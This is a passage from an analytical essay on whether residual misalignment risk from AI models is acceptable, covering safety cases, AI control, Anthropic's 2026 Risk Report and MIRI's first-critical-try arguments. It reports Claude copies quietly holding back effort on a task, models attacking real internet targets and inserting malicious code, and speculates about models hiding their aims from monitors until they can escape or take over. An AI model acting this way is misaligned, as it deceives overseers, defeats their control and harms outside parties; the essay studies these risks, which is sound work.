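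However, the scheming example does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The percentages come from tests designed to tempt models into covert behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work may be far lower. If that rate were 1%, a company that gave its model a million tasks would have about 10,000 cases of scheming. The percentages also don't measure how much damage a single case could do.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* itself warns against relying on a test result of this kind. Engineers justify calling an aircraft safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design, not merely to the absence of crashes during testing. The paper criticises many AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. In its own outline, the claim that a developer has controlled deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) rests on measures taken during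 development, at deployment and afterwards. The outline leaves much of the evidence for the developer to fill in.

The paper also notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the risk seems to be infinite. It addresses this problem with a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, a risk owner can stop reducing a risk when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

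ALARP is stricter than the Gordon–Loeb rule, under which a company stops spending on security once another dollar would save less than a dollar. If "grossly disproportionate" means that another dollar would save less than ten cents, the company with the customer database would spend $1.9 million instead of $532,000, and its chance of a breach would be 2% instead of 6.3%.

But ALARP does not solve the problem of infinite severity. As in the Gordon–Loeb model with an unlimited loss, no cost is ever disproportionate, so the risk owner can never stop spending on safeguards. To get an answer, someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or separately set a maximum probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a new safeguard would cut its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by $500 million, and under the ten-cent rule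 the developer should pay up to $5 billion for it. Both figures depend on the assumed $10 trillion loss and the two assumed probabilities.

A safety case also doesn't help much with hazards that its writers have missed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems, and that safety cases become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. They may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable, high-impact failures.

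### The argument from consistency

Another argument for accepting some risk is that nobody applies a zero-risk rule consistently. If the AI company refused any chance of sabotage, it could not let its model do safety research, but it could not employ human researchers either, because any of them might plant a bug. Companies check references and review code, and accept the risk that remains. Someone who would accept this risk from a person but not from an AI model needs to explain the difference.

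Doing without AI is also risky. Residents of an understaffed care home may wait for help that a robot could have given them. In safety research, refusing to use a model might raise the risk that an AI company wants to avoid. Suppose human reviewers working alone have a 2% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in the next model. Help from the current model lowers this to 1% but adds a 0.2% chance that that model hides a flaw. The total is about 1.2%, so a company that refused to accept the added 0.2% would be left with the larger risk of 2%.

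Risk managers call the principle behind this kind of trade "globally at least equivalent". As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an added risk may be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. The AI Act seems less permissive, since Article 9(5) requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the total residual risk to be acceptable.

The calculation also depends on which alternative the company considers. The 2% assumes that it will build the next model either way. If it could decide not to, it would be comparing a 1.2% risk with one close to zero. The company might reply that a competitor would build one anyway, so it should count only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such comparisons can let the total risk rise gradually without anyone noticing. If developers accept each new model because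 it is only 10% riskier than the last, the risk will be about 2.6 times as high after ten models.

The argument from consistency works well against someone who demands zero risk from every system, but few critics need to demand that. A critic can accept human researchers, spam filters and care robots, and still refuse to rely on a model that is more capable than the people checking its work. This position is consistent, though the critic has to explain why such a model is different.

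### Why "unavoidable" does not mean "acceptable"

The most direct objection to the case is that a risk can be impossible to remove and still be too high. If a headache pill killed one patient in fifty, the fact that no chemist could make it safer would not be a reason to sell it.

Van Lier and colleagues agree that misalignment is "not acceptable simply because it is inevitable", and they keep non-deployment as an option for risks that developers cannot credibly limit. The risk from a system is unavoidable only once people have decided to use it. If building a model with no risk is impossible, an AI company cannot have a duty to do it, but the company can still have a duty not to give the model a particular job, because it can leave that job to people.

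An acceptable level of risk may also be unachievable. Suppose everyone involved, including the people exposed to the risk, agreed to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance per year of catastrophic sabotage, but the best available safeguards reduced it only to one in a thousand. Deploying the model would then be unacceptable, even though everyone had agreed on an acceptable level of risk. Calling the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would not change this, because under the ALARP principle, risk above a certain level is intolerable however much it would cost to reduce.

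When misalignment is mild, it is often easy to show that an unavoidable risk is also acceptable, because people can see the problem and correct it later. A company whose model does safety research has more to prove, because it would have to show that if the model planted a bug, someone would find it before the damage became permanent.

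## The case for acceptance only while harm can be caught and undone

On the conditional view, the company may use its model for safety research only while staff could find any sabotage in time and repair the damage. When a more capable model arrives, the company may continue only if it can show that this condition still holds.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

This case rests on a distinction that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if any small number of the model's decisions matters little, so overseers care only about the model's average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain it. A setting is high-stakes if a handful of decisions could do serious harm before anyone could respond.

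Sorting customer emails is low-stakes. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 emails a day, the worst it can do with any one of them costs the company 10 cents, and staff need two weeks to notice a problem and retrain the model. Even if the model handled every email as badly as possible, the company would lose at most $140,000 over those two weeks. The company can rely on that limit without knowing the model's goals or how likely it is to go wrong.

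The total harm a model can do is at most the number of decisions it makes per day, times the harm from the worst decision, times the number of days until someone corrects it. The harm from one decision may have no useful upper bound if it is irreversible, and the number of days has no such bound if the model can hide what it is doing. The conditional view therefore requires that people can both catch the harm and undo it.

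Christiano wanted to split the alignment problem into two parts. In a low-stakes setting, developers mainly need a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, because further training will correct a model that falls short. In a high-stakes setting, they also need assurance that the model will not do something terrible the first time it gets the chance. Even the low-stakes part is difficult, since retraining fixes only the mistakes that overseers recognise. For example, no single piece of safety research may matter much, but if nobody at the company can tell good research from bad, the model could produce bad research for years.

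The same model can do both low-stakes and high-stakes work. Grading one of a thousand routine experiments is low-stakes because someone can run the experiment again. Deciding whether the next model is safe to release is high-stakes if the company could not recall that model afterwards. The company could therefore be allowed to use its model for the first job but not the second.

### Assuming the model is hostile

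Most alignment research tries to keep a model from attempting sabotage, while control research tries to ensure that any attempt fails. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, who worked mainly at the safety lab Redwood Research, made the basic argument for control in *AI Control* (2023). They assume that the model may be hostile and ask whether it could succeed in sabotage despite the safeguards around it. If it could not, a company can use the model without determining what its aims are.

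Banks already treat their employees this way. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer does not have to decide whether each clerk is honest.

A practical advantage of this approach is that ability is easier to test than motive. A hostile model may behave perfectly whenever someone examines its character, but testers can measure its abilities by asking it to defeat the safeguards and seeing how far it gets. It might fail this test on purpose, so testers also need a way to make it try its hardest.

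The argument fails at some level of capability, because a sufficiently capable model could defeat any given set of safeguards. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept this in *The Case for Ensuring That Powerful AIs Are Controlled* (2024), where they expect control to be feasible for the first models that could transform research, but not for models far more capable than people. Developers would need some other reason to trust those models by the time they exist.

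### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this puts the effort in the wrong place. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that most of the danger comes from later, much stronger systems, not from deliberate scheming by early ones. In the path to disaster he considers more typical, a company asks an early model how to align a superintelligence. The model returns what he calls "slop", work that looks convincing but is wrong. Nobody notices the error, and the company builds the superintelligence. Safeguards against a hostile model don't prevent this, because the early model isn't hostile.

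How much this matters depends on how the risk is split between early and later models. Suppose early models have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, and that if they do not, later models have a 40% chance of causing one. The total risk is 46%. Control research that halved the early risk would lower the total only to 43%.

Defenders of control reply that the early models will also do much of the research on making later models safe. If control lets a company get honest effort from a model it does not trust, the later risk should fall too. In the example, if that research cut the later risk from 40% to 30%, the total would drop to 33.5%, and most of the reduction would come from the later models. Defenders can add that sabotaged research and sloppy research look much the same to a reviewer, so methods for checking for one should help with the other.

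The reply depends on how good the reviewers are, because safeguards can force a model to work but people still have to recognise whether its answer is right. For the alignment of a superintelligence, there may be no experiment that they could safely run to find out. Wentworth's objection therefore makes the conditional view stricter. The company would have to catch a serious error that nobody intended, as well as a model that was trying to do harm.

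### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply the conditional view to real models. It covers the AI company's models as of 15 July, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. Anthropic argues that the misalignment in these models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that staff would probably catch and limit the harm if one began. It does not claim that the models are fully aligned.

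The part on misalignment concerns a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model might hold back effort across safety research in general, or undermine a particular piece of research, as in the example of the hidden bug. It might help a future misaligned model by leaving weaknesses in code or by corrupting that model's training data. It might get out of the company's control by copying itself to outside computers or by running inside the company without permission. Finally, it might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

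For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down into three factors:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The first two factors correspond to the vulnerability and the loss in the Gordon–Loeb model. The third makes the argument conditional, because it depends on whether people can catch and limit the harm.

Anthropic applies the formula to three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it would show up across a wide range of inputs and so probably in training or testing, or it can be context-dependent, which means that its triggers are narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic gives ratings in words instead of numbers:

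| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, in a joint rating with harm | Low, in a joint rating with probability | Low |

Anthropic argues separately that the eight pathways are a sufficient list and that the risk from misalignment which somebody engineers on purpose is low.

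In its argument about mitigation, Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats differently. For most reversible threats, it argues that a model would need many attempts to do catastrophic harm, and that staff would probably detect at least one and could then stop the rest. If staff had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty. A model that needed only one attempt would have a 90% chance of going undetected. So for irreversible threats, chiefly a model that escapes or runs without permission, Anthropic has to argue that staff would notice and respond before the harm became catastrophic.

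Anthropic makes a separate argument about models holding back effort, because no single act reveals it. It reasons that a moderate slowdown in safety research would not be critical, that a severe one would be obvious, and that its researchers are sceptical enough of the models' work to notice. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the blog yage.ai, describes an incident at the company that tests this reasoning. Several copies of Claude were searching for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misaligned. One copy became uneasy about the task, decided only to polish existing methods, and wrote this in a notebook that the copies shared. Others followed its example. The automatic scores stayed normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until a person wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

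Staff caught the problem, and it did no lasting damage. But they caught it because the copies had written down their reasons and somebody chose to look. According to the essay, nothing prompts researchers who watch a score to be sceptical while the score looks fine, and they are likely to look at the underlying work less often as models do more of it.

### Why most of the claims depend on one

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine oversight without leaving evidence that would be noticed. It bases this on the models' poor results on tests of the skills involved, such as reasoning about a plan without writing any of it down.

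Most of the other claims depend on the premise that severe misalignment would leave signs. Anthropic needs it to infer that there is probably no severe misalignment from having seen none in its tests or in daily use. The claims about mitigation also need it, because they assume that staff would see the harm coming.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic initially sees a 10% chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment, and that its tests would catch 95% of such cases and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, that estimate should fall to about 0.6%. But if such a model could hide its misalignment well enough that the tests would catch only 20% of cases, the estimate should fall only to about 8% after the same result. Staff would also stop less of the harm, so the unmitigated fraction might rise from 30% to 90%. Together, these changes would make the risk about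 44 times as high, even though the company would have seen the same evidence in both cases.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false, and it lists stronger covert capabilities among the report's limitations. So the three factors are not independent, because one mistake about what the model can hide would make two of them wrong.

### From "very low" to "low"

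In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The rating rested partly on the models' limited capabilities, which Anthropic (2025) found strongly reassuring about pathways that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while evading detection, but less so about others. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 a similar rating. In April, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, but judged it higher than for earlier models.

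The August rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The main one occurred in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had removed the models' usual safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs a model took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

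Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report. It said that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating as a precaution because the incidents had made it less certain. The company did not wait for proof that its argument had failed, which is how a conditional permission ought to work. But the higher rating did not by itself require Anthropic to do anything differently.

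Other incidents cast more doubt on the claim that staff would catch the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August, while preparing material for outside reviewers. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

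None of this required a covert capability. The evidence was in the transcripts all along, but nobody looked at the right ones for about seven months. In the email example, this would be like taking seven months to retrain the model instead of two weeks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults before, so the misalignment behind the incidents was already known. The incidents therefore bear on the report's ratings for known misalignment, where a high probability makes low harm and good mitigation more important.

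OpenAI had a similar failure during testing, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that monitors only its dangerous models has to know in advance which models are dangerous.

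### Mowshowitz's objections

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. He praises Anthropic for disclosing so much and thinks near-term catastrophe is unlikely. He also thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now. But he had expected stronger arguments for the other claims, and reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk is low.

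One of his objections is that Anthropic worries less about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in narrow circumstances, than about pervasive misalignment. The circumstance could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. A model like that would pass its tests and misbehave when it mattered most, which could make it more dangerous than one that misbehaves everywhere.

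He also doubts that staff would recognise the warning signs. Anthropic already sees and tolerates minor misbehaviour from its models, so an early attempt at something serious might look like one more case of a model cutting corners to finish a task. The 88% in the earlier example would then be too high, because staff could see an attempt and still not act on it.

Anthropic's claim that staff are "somewhat likely" to mitigate even unknown, pervasive misalignment seems almost contradictory to him. If a model were misaligned across a wide range of situations and the company did not know, it would badly misunderstand the model. There would then be little reason to trust the safeguards it had designed based on that misunderstanding.

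Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient. A company that prepares for eight named dangers shows that it can handle dangers it has thought of, but these are not a fair sample of the ones it will meet. The list also covers only deliberate harm. He sees mostly incidental harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, from models pursuing their tasks without regard for what they damaged. Like Wentworth, he thinks the focus on a scheming model leaves out much of the danger.

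He points out that Anthropic calls the risk from engineered misalignment "low". The total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts, so the overall rating cannot be "very low". He would be inclined to call the total risk "medium". Anthropic could hardly prove him wrong, because neither he nor the company has a strict definition of these words. If "low" meant less than one chance in 1,000 per year, they could at least argue about the same number.

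Anthropic says that it should be possible to mitigate weaknesses that a model might leave in code for its successors, and that it would invest the resources if that became necessary. Mowshowitz's most useful objection is that the company should instead make an if-then commitment, stating in advance what would make the mitigation necessary and what it would then do. Without one, the company will have to decide whether it may still use the model at the moment when it most wants to keep using it.

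### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes applying the test earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

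Anthropic's August report mostly covers models that the company was already using. Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, and it first gave Model 2 a limited trial in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that this review is much shorter than the full assessment and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. If a model can break into another company's systems while still in testing, an assessment that begins at deployment comes too late. A requirement to justify each training run would also mean that a developer had to stop unless it had an adequate argument for continuing.

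OpenAI does not claim that developers can already meet this standard. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice. Until then, a company could continue training with documentation that falls well short of a safety case.

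Catching harm quickly also costs money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. Under the conditional view, the developer must pay this to use the model, even if a Gordon–Loeb calculation based on past losses would not justify it.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had arranged the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models during research, then tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and protects against misuse as well as misalignment once outsiders have access. This order makes sense if harm is easiest to undo while the model is contained.

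### When the permission expires

A developer cannot put off acting until staff observe a strong covert capability, because a capability they can observe is not very covert. If staff catch an attempt at sabotage, they learn that the model is willing to try, but not whether that model or a later one has also made attempts they missed.

They can look for signs that a model's misbehavior is becoming harder to catch. Monitors usually read both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down, so they become less useful if models can plan without writing or can tell when they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. This trend makes an old safety argument a poor guide to a new model, though it does not show that the risk from any current model has become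 unacceptable.

Developers can also look at how past incidents came to light, which has the advantage of not requiring them to guess what a model is hiding. At Anthropic, a person who wondered about slow progress found the notebook, and later searches found the break-ins. In another case that ai.rud.is describes, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff learned about it from the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check. If detection systems rarely find a problem first, there are probably other problems that nobody has happened to find.

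A model's record of good behaviour is less informative than it seems. Anthropic warns that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger. Mowshowitz explains that the change in behaviour could come late, because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught will not attempt sabotage until it expects to succeed. It might gain the ability in March, first use it in October, and have a spotless record in between.

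The permission therefore has to end before the model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests its models for hidden planning every six months, and their score doubles every four months. The score could almost triple between tests, so the company would have to stop when it reached about a third of the level at which its safeguards fail, or earlier if it was unsure of that level.

One way to enforce this is to make the permission expire by default, as a US federal agency's authorisation to run an information system can. At each renewal, the company would have to show that the model still could not do irreversible harm without being noticed. Outsiders could check the company's argument, although *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluation group METR's first review of the August report,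 relied on the report alone.

Even a clear signal of misalignment might not make a developer slow down or withdraw its model. In *Would Catching Your AIs Trying to Escape Convince AI Developers to Slow Down or Undeploy?* (2024), Shlegeris doubted that it would, because the developer might dismiss the evidence or fear losing ground to competitors. Mowshowitz expects a company whose model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless to find a reason to change the threshold.

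For now, a mistaken assessment may have limited consequences. A Redwood Research blog post argues that assessments are not yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe regardless of the assessments' results. Some people who build the models do not expect this to last. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) quotes a researcher who told Axios that if companies keep trying to make models much smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

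When that happens, keeping the model from the public will not restore the condition. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but staff use it internally, and most of the eight pathways involve internal use. Novara Media reports that a spokesperson for the company told Axios that holding back a model's release while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". The company in the example would have to stop using its model for safety research, probably just as the model was becoming good enough to do most of it.

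## The case against accepting any risk from a model stronger than its overseers

Defenders of the strictest of the three positions think nobody should use present methods to build a model that could defeat its overseers, even if its developer estimates that the risk is low.

The best-known argument against accepting any such risk is that nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, whereas a bank can improve its checks after each fraud. A separate argument, from the mathematics of gambling, is that a small chance of losing everything becomes a large one if people keep taking it.

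### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls a level of intelligence dangerous if a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone. One of his examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. He calls the first time anyone runs a system at a dangerous level the "first critical try". Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot correct their methods if that try fails badly enough.

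Yudkowsky believes that people could work out how to align AI within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. With a textbook from a century in the future, they could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thinks they are not on course to succeed in the time available and on the first attempt.

Testing weaker models does not solve this problem, in his view. Developers train a model by letting it act and correcting its mistakes, which they cannot do with actions that would kill them. They have to train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also not appear until later. For example, a model might learn to look more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears at a typical time, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does.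 He assumes the timing is typical because there is no data on it, but the estimate illustrates why fixing every known problem may not be enough.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the time Before an AI could kill everyone from the time After. MIRI's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares the problem to deciding whether to make your co-worker Bob dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up. His good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

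Developers could try to test a model by tricking it into believing that it had a real chance to take over. But a model that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, and believing it has a weapon is different from building one. To apply the result to a stronger model, they would need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more intelligent, and they could not properly test that theory until a model actually had a chance to take over.

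Even very good evidence of safety might not be enough. In a parable from the same supplement, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which makes excellent predictions in a thousand areas but gets the orbit of Mercury wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Newton's laws fail at the speeds the journey requires, so a regulator would have to refuse permission because of that tiny error. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would recognise this, which is partly why they want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence rather than regulate the attempt.

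*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) extends the argument to plans that rely on correcting mistakes afterwards. NASA engineers could update the software on the Viking 1 lander by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the lander's ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. The conditional view has a similar weakness, because a company that plans to shut down or retrain a misbehaving model could lose the ability to do so.

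### Why a low estimate does not reassure them

Suppose the company replies that, by its own assessment, its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, explains why this would not convince him. Someone with "ordinary paranoia" imagines possible attacks, considers how likely each one is, and tries to block them. Someone with "security mindset" also defends against mistakes in their own assumptions. To protect a file of passwords, an ordinarily paranoid programmer hides it in a part of the disk that is hard to read. A programmer with security mindset assumes someone might read the file anyway, so they store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are much less useful to a thief.

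According to a later post, *Security Mindset*, a strong argument for security makes as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and concludes with a meaningful guarantee. If an argument depends on three independent assumptions that are each 99.9% likely, there is a 99.7% chance that all three hold. With thirty independent assumptions that are each 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 21%.

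A low estimate can hide this weakness. Suppose the company's figure of one in a million is correct if the company understands its model, but there is a 2% chance that it does not, in which case the risk is 30%. The total risk is then about 0.6%, or 6,000 times the company's figure. Adding safeguards based on the same understanding might lower the one in a million but would barely change the 0.6%. To lower that, the company would need better grounds for believing that it understands the model. If it has only the estimate, its critics conclude that it has counted only the dangers it thought of and has no security argument.

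The estimate also relies on judgment, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count as a bank counts past frauds. Published figures vary a lot. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number". It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50%. The higher figure had no time limit, so the two do not strictly conflict, but a developer has no data for deciding which one to use.

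The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of disaster close to 100% and has not measured it either. A review in Lawfare, which covers national security and law, calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz agrees with most of the thesis but would add "probably" to it.

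However, the case for refusing does not require near-certainty of disaster. If engineers disagree about whether a bridge will stand, the city should keep traffic off it until the people who want to open it show that it will.

### Whether there is more than one try

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish too sharply between Before and After. He writes in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that he expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. People would use each generation of AI to strengthen their defences and study how to control the next, so they would have "more than one chance to get it right".

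On this view, Bob would start as an intern, become a manager, and then perhaps become mayor of a real town, rather than go straight from a mock town to a real country. If he secretly wanted to abuse his power, he would have to hide it perfectly at every stage, while still imperfect at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects failures that grow in size. He accepts that people might explain these failures away, but they would then have missed many chances to respond.

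The reply, in the comments on his post, is that gradual progress does not remove the gap. At some point, developers go from failures they can observe to failures that kill them, and their methods have to work both before and after that change, however gradual it is.

Another commenter describes how warnings could stop early even without a sudden jump. Suppose, on an invented scale, that models can reliably hide their aims from level 5 upwards, but could take over only from level 8. Researchers could then study deceptive models only below level 5, but their methods would have to work at level 8. Models at levels 5 to 7 would give no warning. This would require a model at level 6 to be willing to wait for a successor to take over. Barak doubts that a model would identify with future models in this way. If he is right, some models will probably act too soon and get caught.

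Joe Carlsmith (2024), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, writes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, such as the moon landing, generally by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. He recognises that the worry about AI is that developers may not be able to practise in this way.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is Mars Observer, a probe NASA launched in 1992 after eight years of preparation. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. AI developers understand the inside of their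 models far less well than NASA understood space.

Both sides therefore agree that developers can learn from weaker models, but disagree about whether they can learn enough. Neither the moon landing nor Mars Observer can settle that question. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Sam Marks argues that each new level of capability brings some chance of catastrophe, and that preparing with weaker models can lower that chance substantially. He thinks Yudkowsky has not given good reasons to expect otherwise.

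Marks also expects only a limited number of these dangerous steps, because eventually either a catastrophe occurs or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest safely. Five steps with a 2% risk each would carry a total risk of about 9.6%. If preparation made each step half as risky as the one before, the total would be about 3.8%.

### The argument from ruin

If the steps never ended, a 2% risk at each would eventually lead to catastrophe. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a general rule on this kind of calculation. They wrote about crops and nuclear power, not AI. They use "ruin" to mean an irrecoverable loss, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. A risk of ruin that seems small enough to take once will seem small enough to take again, and someone who keeps taking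 it will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

If the risk is p per year, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving five centuries is less than 1%. A much smaller risk only delays the decline. At a risk of one in ten thousand a year, the chance of survival falls to 37% after 10,000 years.

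Large gains do not compensate for this, because ruin ends the gains too. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets their whole fortune, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises their expected wealth by 20%, so after ten bets the average outcome is about six times the original stake, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke. The average is high only because the rare gambler who wins all ten bets ends up with 1,024 times the original stake. Humanity is in the position of a single gambler, so the average over many gamblers is a poor guide.

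Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it is permanent. No finite benefit could then justify any risk of ruin, as with infinite severity under the ALARP principle. This part of their argument is weaker, because it would give no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin to a one-in-two chance if both were infinitely bad. The argument about repeated bets does not depend on infinite harm.

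They limit their rule to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. Small amounts of nuclear power do not qualify, because even a serious accident stays local. They also treat some risks as practically zero because of a very long record, such as the trillions of natural variations life on Earth has survived, but no AI developer has a comparable record.

### A lifetime risk budget

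Repeated risks make eventual ruin certain only if they do not shrink fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 2%, and the chance of ever being ruined is slightly lower, about 1.99%, because ruin can happen only once. More generally, as long as no single year brings certain ruin, there is some chance of surviving forever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

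The philosopher Toby Ord uses this idea in *The Precipice* (2020), in passages that *What is existential security* quotes. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He calls reducing this risk to zero "an impossible target" and says that trying might well be counterproductive. He argues that humanity should instead set a strict risk budget for its entire future and treat it as a non-renewable resource.

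In Ord's example, a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%. He thinks this reduction might be easier than it sounds, because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would help in every later century. People might also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

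A residual risk above zero can therefore be a coherent target even when failure would be permanent. But the target has to cover all years and models combined. A company that allows itself a 1% risk every year sets no limit on its total risk. At that rate, it would use up almost all of a 2% lifetime limit in two years.

The total also depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls. If the yearly risk started at 1% but halved only every five years, the total would be about 9.5% instead of 2%. If it instead doubled every year because models were improving faster than safeguards, the chance of surviving seven years would be 18%.

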